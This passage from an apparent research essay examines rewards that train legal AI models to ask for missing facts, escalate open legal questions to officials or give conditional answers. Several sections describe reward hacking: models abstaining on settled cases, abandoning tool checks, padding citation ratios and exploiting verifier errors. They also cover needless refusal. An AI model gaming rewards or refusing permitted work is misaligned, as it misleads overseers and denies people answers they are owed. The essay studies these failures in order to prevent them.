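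Tong and colleagues designed a reward that ranks questions above conditional answers and plain abstentions, and compared it with a simpler reward for saying "I don't know". An eight-billion-parameter model trained with their reward scored 51.7 on their test of responses to missing premises, against 48.7 with the simpler reward and 8.7 after training only on answerable problems. The three-point gain over the simpler reward is modest, and the test uses the same categories as their reward. Abstention appeared early in training, while questions and conditional answers increased more slowly. This suggests that a legal model might also learn to withhold an answer well before it learns which kind of abstention to use.

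In shorter runs, raising the proportion of incomplete problems from 30% to 50% improved the missing-premise score from 43.8 to 53.2, but accuracy on ordinary school mathematics fell from 90% to 82%. Anyone training a legal model would have to find a similar balance between determined and undetermined cases.

### Training where no program can compute the answer

All of these systems learned mainly from questions with a known gap or a known answer. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge whether evidence supports a causal claim, which no formal procedure can decide. The prompts told the model to act on a flawed analysis without asking it to assess the evidence. The model correctly refused in 25% of 40 cases before training and in all 40 afterwards. It also named the specific flaw, such as a common cause behind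 both events. It wrongly refused 1.1% of 281 sound claims.

When Yin scrambled which training answers went with which claims, the model wrongly refused 91.1% of the sound claims. A legal model might become similarly indiscriminate if the verifier used in training attached the wrong cause to cases.

The experiment provides little evidence about GRPO itself, because supervised fine-tuning alone had already brought correct refusals to 100%. Language models in separate sessions, not human experts, rated the refusals. The automatic judge that Yin used for the training reward was also unreliable. It rated 56% of the scrambled model's responses correct, while the separate sessions rated 5% correct. That gap is a reason to check escalations by running the readings through code wherever possible.

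### Training models to hand cases over

Research on "learning to defer" trains a system to decide which cases to pass to a human expert. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) has a model choose between acting and escalating, given a stated penalty for a wrong action and another for escalating. It uses supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning to move the model towards the option with the lowest expected penalty. Stating the penalties affected the model's choices only when it reasoned at length first, so a legal model may also need to compare its options at length before deciding.

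Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that an expert's reliability can change because people get tired and have biases, yet most earlier methods assume it is fixed. Their system uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong decisions to decide whether to defer. It adapted better than earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection.

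Those tasks have reference answers, so a researcher can score the expert against them. An open-textured term may have no such answer, and opposite rulings on the same pay cut may both be permissible. A trainer therefore can't base the reward for escalating on how often the official is right. The proposed reward avoids this problem because the verifier checks only whether the law leaves the question open, not how the official rules.

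## How training can go wrong when abstention is rewarded

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the trainer didn't intend. A model can earn a reward for abstaining by giving up on hard cases or asking unnecessary questions. The verifier can also misidentify the cause of the doubt and reward the wrong kind of abstention.

### Giving up on hard cases that the law settles

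Suppose the correct answer is clearly "eligible", but reaching it requires reading a long file and following a chain of exceptions, and a model gets cases like this right only 40% of the time. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, answering scores −0.2 on average. A plain "I don't know" scores 0, so training pushes the model towards abstaining on a question that the law settles.

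Small changes in the reward for abstaining can have large effects. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions. Granite-3.3-2B almost never abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, and abstained on every question when it was 0.3. With the same 0.3 reward, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. A trainer therefore can't assume that a reward that worked for one model will work for another.

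A model that stops answering also stops getting better at answering. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study rewards that pay a fixed amount *b* for a response that no program checks, such as "I don't know", and *r* for an attempt that passes a check. If attempts succeed with probability *p*, attempting pays more when:

*p* × *r* / *b* > 1

Training can raise *p*, but only while the model keeps making attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with logic puzzles. The model could claim without proof that a conclusion followed, which always earned a reward, or try to show that it didn't follow, which earned a larger reward if a program accepted its work. They started four runs just below the threshold, at 0.95. On puzzles where the conclusion didn't follow, all four runs first drifted towards the unproved claim, then recovered and gave the correct verdict 68% to 85% of the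 time. In four other runs, they rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. All four of these runs collapsed into making the unproved claim, because better attempts didn't increase the reward.

As a remedy, they propose rewarding attempts generously at first, then cutting that reward once the model's success rate has risen. A legal trainer could keep the reward for abstaining low until the model answers most determined cases correctly. Rewarding one response too highly causes a different error. When *p* × *r* / *b* was 3, two models that earned *r* for proving a program faulty also called about half of the correct programs faulty. A legal model rewarded too highly for requesting facts might likewise start requesting them when the file is complete.

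Some schemes give the largest reward for abstaining on the questions a model fails most often. *TIAR* (2026) sets the reward for abstaining at 1 if every attempt at a question fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds. Under that rule, a model would receive the maximum reward for abstaining on a determined case if all its attempts failed. Trainers of legal models should instead base the reward on the verifier's verdict and use the failure rate only to choose which cases need more practice.

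Another remedy is to penalize needless abstention. When *Abstain-R1* removed its penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, false refusals rose and accuracy on those questions dropped sharply. The illustrative reward of 0 for "I don't know" in a determined case may therefore be too high. A reward of −0.2 would remove the advantage of abstaining in the 40% example, but the model would guess somewhat more when it can't tell whether a case is determined. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining during training, moving it towards −1 when the model refuses far too often and towards 1 when it refuses far too rarely.

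Asking the model to state its confidence can create the same problem. The commonly used Brier score penalizes the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has an average penalty of 0.21. If it abstains, the scorer counts that as a wrong answer, so stating zero confidence makes the penalty zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models trained on this score abstained on almost every question. Rewards that were never higher for a wrong answer than for a right one generally reduced abstention.

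### Why reasoning training can have the opposite effect

Models trained to reason often abstain too little. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models these were built from, and found that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, which the training had targeted.

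That figure doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models learned by imitating written reasoning. Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Its abstention fell after the stage that used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a clear-cut reward for correctness discourages models from handling uncertainty well.

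The main measure is recall, which does not penalize needless abstentions, but Kirichenko and colleagues report the same trend in F1. A small language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap between reasoning models' internal representations of a problem and their final answers. If that's right, a trainer may need to reward acting on doubt more than detecting it.

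Newer results are mixed. In Jung and colleagues' 2026 Korean test, described earlier, GPT-5 was worse at noticing a missing statute when it reasoned more, which fits the older pattern. But rewarding accuracy alone increased abstention in Tsvilodub and colleagues' training, where most questions were unanswerable and abstaining on them counted as accurate. The harm reported in *AbstentionBench* therefore probably comes from what the training rewarded rather than from reasoning itself. None of these studies repeated the original comparison with current frontier models.

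The mix of training cases matters especially for people without lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that legal benchmarks use facts that experts have already selected and organised, while people who represent themselves often leave out important facts. Training aimed at those benchmarks could raise scores while making models less reliable for these people. This is an inference from the 24% result, and the paper did not measure it. A trainer can check for this problem by including both incomplete and unsettled cases in every evaluation and reporting needless abstentions separately from missed abstentions.

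### Abstaining without doing the work

A model rewarded for the right label can learn to guess it without examining the case. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a program solves a programming-contest problem. The model could run its own tests before answering. In one trial run, the reward depended only on whether the verdict was right, and 85% of the training programs were faulty.

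The model largely stopped testing. Its tool calls fell from an average of 4.9 per attempt to fewer than one, and the share of attempts that used no tools rose from 45% to above 70%. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. A model that labeled every training program faulty would have been right 85% of the time.

Unemployment claims could produce the same shortcut, since adjudicators in the study mentioned earlier sought more facts in 87% of them. Suppose the training files had that mix, the remaining 13% were determined, and the verifier checked only the type of response. Using the illustrative payoffs, a model that always sent a fact request would earn about 0.5 per case without reading any file:

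0.87 × 0.6 − 0.13 × 0.2 ≈ 0.50

Deng and colleagues changed the reward so that a model rejecting a program earned most of it only by supplying a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. Agreeing that the program was faulty earned 0.05. Producing a valid test input earned another 0.15 in two steps, and breaking the program with that input earned 0.75. Naming the right type of failure added the last 0.05. After training with this reward, the share of faulty programs that the model could break rose from 41% to 63%, and verdict accuracy on their new benchmark rose from 71% to 87%.

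The model can prove that either kind of abstention is warranted by showing that the case could be decided either way. For an escalation, it is enough to give two admissible readings that lead to opposite verdicts on the same facts. When the model requests a fact, it should name the missing fact and supply two versions of the file that agree with the record, differ only in that fact and lead to opposite verdicts under the same admissible reading.

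In the version of the pay-cut case where the record omits whether the worker objected, one file would add that she objected by email and the other that she never objected. The verifier runs both and gets "eligible" and "not eligible". The model can't reuse this pair for every claim, because if the record already includes her objection, the second file contradicts it and the proof fails.

Correct programs have no such proof in Deng and colleagues' setting, because failing to find a bug doesn't show that none exists. The model could still guess "accepted" and earn the full reward. An extra penalty of 0.5 for wrongly accepting a program raised the precision of the model's acceptances on hard problems from 78% to 81%. But the share of correct programs it recognised fell from 77% to 63%, and the final model didn't use the penalty.

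A legal verifier with complete lists of facts and readings can also prove that a case is determined, so it can check every response before rewarding it. Bottman and Oblomkov did this with their logic puzzles, rewarding either verdict only when there was a valid proof. The models gave the true verdict on 90% to 99.5% of the puzzles where bluffing had been a risk.

A valid proof can still accompany a poor explanation. Three programmers reviewed 400 diagnoses from Deng and colleagues' model. Among those with a counterexample for a program that ran, the counterexample worked for 72% of the correct diagnoses and 10% of the wrong or empty ones. The check is a useful signal of quality, but it can't replace lawyers reading a sample of the requests and referrals.

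Preventing endless questioning requires further safeguards. If a file lacks three facts and the trainer adds up the rewards over a conversation, asking about them one at a time earns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, while asking about all three at once earns 0.6. Scoring each response as a separate case removes the incentive to split the request. The verifier must also update the record when an answer doesn't help. If the worker says she can't remember whether she objected, the fact is still missing and could still change the verdict, so asking again would earn another 0.6. The verifier should mark the fact as unobtainable from her and treat a repeated question as needless.

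Models can repeat themselves even without a reward for doing so. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose its own searches while checking claims. In 99 of 193 investigations of Wikipedia-based claims, the process ended because the agent repeated an earlier action. The agent was no more accurate than a single search.

### Padding a score based on a ratio

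A reward based on a proportion can rise even when the errors remain. The training study *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* tested this with a reward for the share of statute citations that were real. A response that cites one real statute and one invented one scores 0.5. Repeating the real citation nine more times raises the score to 10/11, or about 0.91, even though the invented citation is still there.

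Conventional GRPO produced this behaviour:

| Training | Share of real citations | Score for applying statutes | Citations per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 |
| GRPO with the citation reward throughout | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 |
| Citation reward withdrawn when progress stalled | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 |

With GRPO, the average number of times a response mentioned each correct and relevant statute rose from 1.21 to 4.87. The method in the last row tracks the model's score on separate development cases. When the best score stops improving enough, the method switches off the extra reward and restores the best earlier version of the model. The gain in applying statutes is small and comes from one fixed set of cases, but the drop in repetition is large.

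A model can pad its fact requests in the same way. Suppose a trainer rewards the share of a model's questions that concern a relevant fact. A model could ask about the worker's objection in five ways, add one irrelevant question and score 5/6. The verifier should count each fact once, however many times the model asks about it, and deduct points for each irrelevant fact. For an escalation, it should count two differently worded readings as one if they give the same verdict on every version of the file.

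### When the verifier gets the cause wrong

Even a carefully designed reward depends on the verifier's labels. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a verifier's mistakes with two rates. The false-acceptance rate, ρ₀, is the chance that it accepts a wrong response, and the false-rejection rate, ρ₁, is the chance that it rejects a right one. If a right response should score 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is:

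average score = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × true score + ρ₀

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, right responses score 0.8 on average and wrong ones score 0.1. Right responses still score higher, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7.

False rejections withhold rewards from good responses, which slows learning. Cai and colleagues cite a mathematics dataset in which more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. False acceptances train the model to repeat whatever the verifier wrongly accepted. The same paper cites language-model judges that accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. If a judge checking escalations wrongly accepted empty referrals at the same rates, an empty referral in an open-texture case would earn between 0.21 and 0.40 on average instead of nothing.

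For legal abstentions, the pattern of errors matters more than the overall rate. Suppose the verifier labels 10% of open-texture cases as missing facts because it treats the disputed term as an unstated fact. In those cases it pays 0.6 for asking the worker "Was the cut unreasonable?" and −0.6 for a proper escalation. The average payoffs depend on how the mistakes are distributed:

| Mislabelled cases | Escalation | Asking whether the cut was unreasonable |
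|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| A random 10% of cases on every term | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Every case on "unreasonable", which make up 10% of the total | −0.60 | 0.60 |

With random errors, escalation stays well ahead and the model should still learn to prefer it. In the last row, the overall error rate is also 10%, but the model learns to ask every worker with a disputed pay cut a question she can't settle. More training makes this worse. In general, if a fraction *q* of the cases on a term have the wrong label, escalation pays more only when:

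0.6 − 1.2*q* > −0.2 + 0.8*q*

This holds when *q* is below 0.4. The concentrated pattern is the more likely one in law, because if an encoder marks a term wrongly once, the verifier applies that mistake to every case.

Cai and colleagues correct for known error rates by rescaling each score:

corrected score = (observed score − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With the rates of 0.1 and 0.2 used above, an accepted response gets a score of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Right responses then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they should. Cai and colleagues also offer a version that needs only the false-rejection rate and was more stable under heavy noise. In their mathematics experiments, both versions did better than training with uncorrected scores.

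Neither correction works for "unreasonable", in the last row of the table. The verifier rejects every right response and always accepts the wrong question, so both error rates are 1, but the method requires ρ₀ + ρ₁ to be less than 1. The method also assumes that the rates are the same for every case, although Cai and colleagues report that it still helped when they broke that assumption. Averaging the error rates over all terms would hide the failure on "unreasonable", so a legal trainer should estimate them for each term separately.

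They estimate false rejections by sending a random sample of rejected responses to a second checker as appeals, a method that is useful here too. Suppose the verifier rejects 100 escalations about "unreasonable", and a lawyer reviews a random 20 and finds that 15 were proper. Since the lawyer reviewed a fifth of the rejections, the estimate is 15 / 0.2 = 75 false rejections. A rate that high calls for correcting the label on the term and rerunning the affected cases, since rescaling the scores would leave the wrong label in place.

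### Abstentions that the model did not choose

A system can also report an abstention that its model never made. Pavlíček and colleagues studied a fact-checker in which a language model judged each claim and rules then replaced poorly supported verdicts with "not enough information". They tested it on 293 claims, using small collections of evidence that annotators had already selected. The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims labelled true or false, and the model had received all the annotated evidence for 33 of them. The rules caused 18 of these 33 abstentions, and the model chose the other 15.

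Some of the rules were triggered for poor reasons. One required an extra review of claims that reported somebody's words, and it applied to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. Across all 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts. They removed ten correct verdicts, turned five wrong ones into correct abstentions, and changed nine from one wrong verdict to another.

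The share of such abstentions that comes from the rules depends on the model. When ten models judged a fixed set of evidence under an earlier version of the rules, the rules caused only 85 of the 476 abstentions. Pavlíček and colleagues had not checked whether that evidence was complete, so some of the other abstentions may have been justified. A developer who saw only the final verdicts could not tell whether to retrain the model or repair a rule.

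Such a rule could also cause training to reward unsupported answers. Suppose the model answers "eligible" although the file doesn't say whether the worker objected. The rule changes the answer to "undetermined" because the file doesn't support it, and the new answer matches the verifier's verdict. If the trainer scores this final output, the model is rewarded for an abstention it didn't make, and training reinforces the unsupported "eligible". The trainer should therefore score the model's response before any rule changes it.

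For each case, a legal verifier should log:

- the model's original response, the final output and any rule that changed one into the other;
- the verifier's verdict and the reported cause, with the pair of completions or readings that proves it;
- the version of the encoded statute, the marks on its terms and the list of admissible readings;
- any time-out, crash or unreadable reply, recorded as a failure and not as an abstention.

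A constraint solver that runs out of time has not shown that a case is undetermined. If it reports "undetermined" anyway, training rewards the model for abstaining on the long, complicated cases it most needs to learn to answer. The trainer should leave those cases out until the solver finishes them.

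## Whether open-textured questions should go to a human

The proposed scheme rewards a model for referring an open-textured question to an official, which makes sense only if an official ought to answer it. A developer could instead reward a well-organised argument, an answer that covers each reading of the law, or the model's own best judgment.

### The case for leaving the choice to people

Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga (2026), in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, argue that legal AI must be able to recognise and report when the law gives no determinate answer, an ability they call formal irresolution. They work on marine biodiversity, where three treaties overlap: the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Nagoya Protocol and the BBNJ Agreement, which covers areas beyond national jurisdiction. A lawyer asked which rules apply would explain what the answer depends on, whereas a language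 model tends to pick one reading and present it as settled.

Nanda and colleagues mainly argue that this doubt comes from the law itself, not from gaps in the model's knowledge. More data can teach a model a treaty's date, but if two treaties impose incompatible duties on the same activity, more data can't resolve the conflict. Somebody has to choose an interpretation, and Nanda and colleagues hold that human legal actors should make that choice.

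They add that a hidden choice can harm the people least able to notice it. Small island states and Indigenous communities often lack the lawyers to tell settled law from one contestable reading. If the system shows them only that reading, they may never learn of another that would serve them better. Likewise, if a model's answer is that the pay cut was reasonable, the worker may never argue that only local pay rates should count.

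Their worked example concerns a research consortium that collects genetic material from sea life, partly in a coastal state's waters and partly beyond national jurisdiction. It relies on an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge and puts the genetic sequences in open databases. A company later uses the data to develop a product. Nanda and colleagues propose three types of output:

- A determinate answer, where the provisions agree. The BBNJ Agreement clearly requires its parties to give notice before collection and to ensure that the material and data go into public repositories.
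- A presentation of competing obligations, where the law is contested. The Nagoya Protocol requires users of traditional knowledge to share benefits with the community, but doesn't reach knowledge about resources from beyond national jurisdiction. The BBNJ Agreement covers those areas but leaves its relationship to the Protocol's rule unresolved.
- An acknowledgement of incompleteness, where the system may have missed a provision. One warning sign is a retrieved article that refers to another article the system did not retrieve.

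The last type covers missing law, and none of the three is a request for a missing fact. If the file did not show where the consortium had collected its samples, the system would also need a way to ask.

The supporting experiment tested only retrieval. Four models searched 377 treaty provisions to answer 15 questions, and the best had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.53, so it missed almost half of the relevant provisions. That supports the warning about incompleteness, but doesn't show that a system can reliably label contested law or that users decide better when it does.

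Nanda and colleagues also appeal to the EU AI Act, which requires transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14) for high-risk systems. They argue that when every answer is given with equal confidence, a reviewer has no principled way to choose which ones to examine. Flagging the contested answers would give the reviewer specific answers to examine.

This is a good argument for flagging, but Article 14 doesn't require a model to escalate. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that a human must be able to override the system but need not be present. It also predicts that, until late 2027, contracts will determine whether a system's human fallback is real.

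Another reason to involve an official concerns power more than knowledge. *The Order of Physical Law* describes a judgment as an exercise of power that removes indeterminacy by fixing the parties' rights. On this view, an adjudicator who rules for the worker gives her an entitlement that the law had left open. A model's answer would not give her that entitlement, even if it used the same words and offered better reasons.

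### Rewarding a well-structured argument

Heydari and Leowald propose a way to check part of an open-textured analysis without deciding the question. A language model translates the law into a formal language that extends Catala with obligations, permissions, prohibitions and dates. A small separate program, the kernel, checks the translation, and the language model then explains the steps that passed. The kernel guarantees that the results of calculations, such as deadlines, follow from the encoded rules, but for open-textured questions it guarantees only the structure of the argument.

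Their example is the Commerce Clause, which lets the US Congress regulate commerce between the states. One ground for a federal law is that the activity it regulates substantially affects that commerce. Heydari and Leowald encode five questions for this ground:

1. Is the activity economic?
2. Does the law tie the conduct to movement between states?
3. Did Congress make findings about the effect on commerce?
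4. Is the causal link too remote?
5. Does the law enter an area traditionally left to the states?

The model marks each factor "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and has to give a reason. The kernel checks that the model has addressed all five factors, in the right order and without inconsistency, but it can't check whether the activity is economic.

The required order can be disputed. In the encoded test, the other factors can't overcome a finding that the activity is not economic. Yet in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court declined to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of noneconomic activity. An encoder who fixes the order therefore chooses a reading of the law, which the kernel then enforces.

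For the pay-cut claim, the kernel could require the model to discuss every factor that Colorado's guidance lists, such as the employer's finances. A verifier could also compare each statement with the record and reject an argument that wrongly called the employer profitable. But an argument that never mentioned the local pay range, the worker's best point, would pass unless the encoder had added it to the list.

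Two complete arguments could also earn the same score while reaching opposite conclusions. GRPO updates a model only on differences in score, so training would not change which side the model tends to favour. A model that sided with employers in 80% of such cases before training could still do so afterwards, with better-organised arguments.

Heydari and Leowald's proposed reward scores the translated program, so rewarding the structure of an argument would extend their proposal. They also leave open-textured choices to human judgment and want their system to expose those choices. Their checks would therefore work well on the material that a model sends when it escalates a question, and using them there should help the official see what each side relies on.

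### Stating the outcome under each reading

A conditional answer gives the result under each admissible reading and leaves the choice open. In the full-record version, the answer would be that the worker is eligible if only local pay rates count, and ineligible if the employer's losses excuse a cut to the whole grade.

A verifier can check a conditional answer thoroughly by running each reading on the record, as it does for an escalation. Unlike an escalation, a conditional answer doesn't require anyone to choose between the readings, so it can go to a person who only wants advice. The school-admissions program of Arias and colleagues already gives conditional answers.

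The verifier can't check whether the encoder's list of readings is complete. Suppose a competent adjudicator would excuse the employer's losses only if managers had taken the same cut. If this reading isn't on the list, the conditional answer will omit it and still earn full marks. The answer also doesn't show which reading an official is more likely to adopt, and people may assume that two branches are equally likely.

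Long answers are also a problem, because three open-textured terms with two readings each produce eight combinations. A model can group these by outcome, for example by writing that the worker wins unless the official accepts both of the employer's points. The verifier can then check that summary against all eight combinations.

A conditional answer doesn't finish an agency's work, because the worker needs to know whether she will be paid. The agency can use the answer's two branches to frame the question for an adjudicator, who must still decide it.

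### Giving the best reading

The third alternative is to have the model choose. Ronald Dworkin gave this idea its best-known philosophical support in the 1970s, when he argued that even hard cases generally have right answers. He thought judges find them by looking for the principles that best fit and justify the existing law. On this view, if two adjudicators disagree about the pay cut, at least one of them is wrong.

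In *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, Capps (2025) tentatively reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Dworkin's claim that moral principles always help to determine the law. He argues for it partly by defending epistemicism and its hidden sharp boundaries. He imagines a ban on yellow houses and a row of houses that shade from yellow to orange. Many people resist the idea that one house is the last yellow one, but if they put a borderline zone between the yellow houses and the rest, that zone needs a first house and a last one, which makes two sharp boundaries instead of one.

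Capps argues that a boundary nobody can find can still guide judges, because they can estimate it, much as a cook cuts two tablespoons of butter by eye. Two judges who estimate it in good faith may reach different answers, and both have done their duty even though at most one is right.

A verifier can check that a best-reading answer matches at least one admissible reading. In the full-record case, "eligible" and "not eligible" both pass. To reward only one, the trainer needs another standard, and the obvious choice is the outcomes of past claims.

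Past case outcomes are an unsafe standard for labels. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) points out that some legal outcomes depend on interventions that might have gone differently, which makes the correct label unknowable. In its study of the European Court of Human Rights, different ways of filling in such labels led to different predictions. For example, a worker who lost her claim over a pay cut might have won with a lawyer. If the trainer labels the cut "reasonable" because she lost, the model learns the effect of her not having a lawyer as though it were law.

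A trainer could instead ask ten adjudicators to decide the same file and reward the model for predicting how they split. If six found the cut unreasonable, the best forecast would be 60%. This forecast can be checked and would help a worker decide whether to appeal, but it measures what officials tend to do, and the six could be wrong if, as Dworkin argued, such questions have right answers.

Capps also argues that burdens of persuasion, which decide who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, break legal ties as well as factual ones. A Colorado claimant has the initial burden of establishing eligibility, so on this view she would lose if there were a true tie over "unreasonable." This conflicts with the earlier treatment of burdens, which applied them only to missing facts.

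Even if Capps is right, a verifier shouldn't treat every disagreement between admissible readings as a tie. The two adjudicators each think one side has the better case, so neither would reach the tiebreaker. Capps accepts that courts rarely use burdens this way and that a tie is as hard to recognise as a narrow win. The result may also depend on the theory of vagueness. If a borderline statement is neither true nor false, the party with the burden loses, but if it is both true and false, that party wins. A verifier that applied the first rule automatically would deny every claim in which the readings diverged.

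Even if a question has a right answer, that also doesn't settle who should give it. Silk discusses Scott Soames's argument that lawmakers use vague words to leave hard cases to later adjudicators, who will know more about the facts. Soames thought that epistemicists, who hold that vague words have sharp but hidden boundaries, could not explain this practice. Silk argues that they can, and describes a possible legal system in which a vague word has such a boundary but judges are still permitted to decide a borderline case either way.

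The US Supreme Court took a similar position on statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The majority held that every statute has a single best meaning and that courts, not agencies, must find it. But it accepted that a statute can give an agency flexibility by using a word such as "reasonable". So a person can reject Nanda and colleagues' claim that the law is indeterminate and still agree that a particular official should decide.

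This makes authority the better reason to escalate. When the model's output would decide the claim, an open question should go to the official with legal authority to decide it. When the model only advises, it can give a conditional answer and, if it has a tested forecast, say which result is more likely, as lawyers routinely do for clients.

### Too few reviewers, or reviewers who defer

Referring questions to a human works only if someone has time to answer them. Suppose an agency's adjudicators can rule on 40 referred questions a day and a model sends them 50. After 20 working days, 200 claimants are waiting. If the law already settles 15 of the 50, a verifier that rejects those referrals cuts the daily total to 35, and the queue stops growing. Grouping claims that share a question of law would reduce the load further.

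The system also needs a rule for unanswered referrals. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, gives an example based on Article 14 in which a purchase order of €50,000 or more goes to a human reviewer. If the reviewer doesn't respond within 600 seconds, the system refuses the order. A company can usually resubmit the order the next day, but in a benefits office the same rule would deny claims because the office was short of staff. An unanswered claim should therefore stay open and move to another official.

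Reviewers with enough time may still accept whatever the machine suggests, a tendency known as automation bias. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to let overseers stay alert to this bias, and requires organisations using those systems to assign trained staff with enough authority to intervene. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes a failure of the first safeguard, one which the Act "anticipates and cannot prevent". Neither Nanda and colleagues nor Heydari and Leowald tested how reviewers respond to their proposed outputs.

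An official has less to defer to when the model escalates a question without a recommendation than when it gives its best reading. But the official may still assume the two listed readings are the only ones, or trust a summary that omits a fact. The agency could vary the order of the readings, give the official the full file, and ask for a reason before the case is closed. It could also plant test referrals with an error in the summary and count how many officials notice. If few do, human review isn't providing the protection that justifies its cost.

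### People with nobody to ask

Many people who use a legal model can't take an open-textured question to a lawyer. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer. The paper also argues that people without lawyers are less able to check an AI answer and may trust it more when it supports a mistaken belief. Telling them to consult a professional may not help them.

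If the model answers with its best reading of the law, people without a lawyer at least have something to act on, but they are also the least likely to notice if the answer is wrong. Someone with a pending claim doesn't need a lawyer to escalate the question, because an official already has to decide the claim. The model can help the worker write to the adjudicator, explain that only one reading favours her, and point to the facts that support it.

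A worker who asks before she quits is a harder case. She has no claim yet for an adjudicator to decide, and she may have to answer her employer tomorrow. The model should explain that the law leaves the question open, that quitting could leave her without benefits, and that objecting in writing before she accepts the new wage may help. If the model refused to discuss the outcome, it would hide a risk she needs to know about.

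A trainer can account for this difference by recording whether the person has access to a decision-maker. If no referral is possible, a correct conditional answer with practical next steps could earn the same reward that escalation earns when referral is possible.

### Sending the question to the right person

The right human to ask depends on the question. An adjudicator can decide whether this worker's cut was unreasonable, but a conflict between the agency's guidance and the statute needs someone with authority over the guidance or, on appeal, a court. Negligence is often a question for a jury, but a jury can't answer it months before the trial. A model advising a driver's lawyer at that stage should say that the question is for the jury and explain what follows if the jury finds negligence and if it doesn't.

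The encoder can record who should receive each open question at each stage of a case, and the verifier can then reject an escalation addressed to the wrong recipient. These records need their own updates because agencies reorganise and courts change who decides what.

A federal court facing an unsettled question of state law can often certify it to the state's highest court, which is best placed to answer it. Colorado's appellate rules allow this if the answer may determine the pending case and there appears to be no controlling precedent. The federal court must state the question and all the relevant facts, and the state court may decline to answer.

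A model can escalate a question in the same form. The two readings show that the answer could change the result, the search for precedent shows that no binding decision settles the question, and the record supplies the facts. The official should also be free to reword the question, since the model may have framed it badly.

The comparison with certification is imperfect. A certified question must be one of law, such as whether an employer's losses count. Whether a particular cut was unreasonable would normally depend too much on one worker's facts to qualify. A model also has no power to certify a question. A federal court can instead predict what the state court would hold, which resembles giving a best-reading answer, except that the federal judge has authority to decide the case.

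### The cost of asking for facts

Fact requests take up the claimant's time, even if they seem harmless beside escalations because they don't require an official's judgment. Afane and colleagues note that adjudicators gather information through interviews and requests for documents, and that claimants may not know which facts matter. A phone call to ask whether the claimant objected takes a minute, but a request for payroll records may require her to contact the employer she has just left, while she has no wage.

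Some people will give up when asked for more information. Suppose each request causes 10% of the remaining claimants to abandon their claims. Three separate requests would leave about 73%, while one letter with all three questions would leave 90%. Asking questions one at a time can avoid unnecessary ones, but the repeated requests are a small burden only in a live conversation. The model should usually ask for everything in the settling set at once when it asks by letter.

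The wording of a question can also affect the evidence. A worker asked "Did you object before you quit?" can tell which answer will help her. "What did you say to your manager about the new wage?" is less leading and may bring out details that an adjudicator can check. A trainer who rewards only the exact name of the missing fact would favour the first question, so the verifier should accept the second as a request for the same fact.

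The illustrative reward sets a penalty of 0.2 for a needless fact request and 0.6 for a needless escalation. Those numbers are suitable when a fact request takes only a phone call. If a demand for payroll records burdens the claimant as much as a referral burdens the official, both penalties should be 0.6, which raises the threshold for asking from 40% to 50%. An agency that counted only its own staff costs would set the penalty too low, because most of the burden of a request falls on the claimant.
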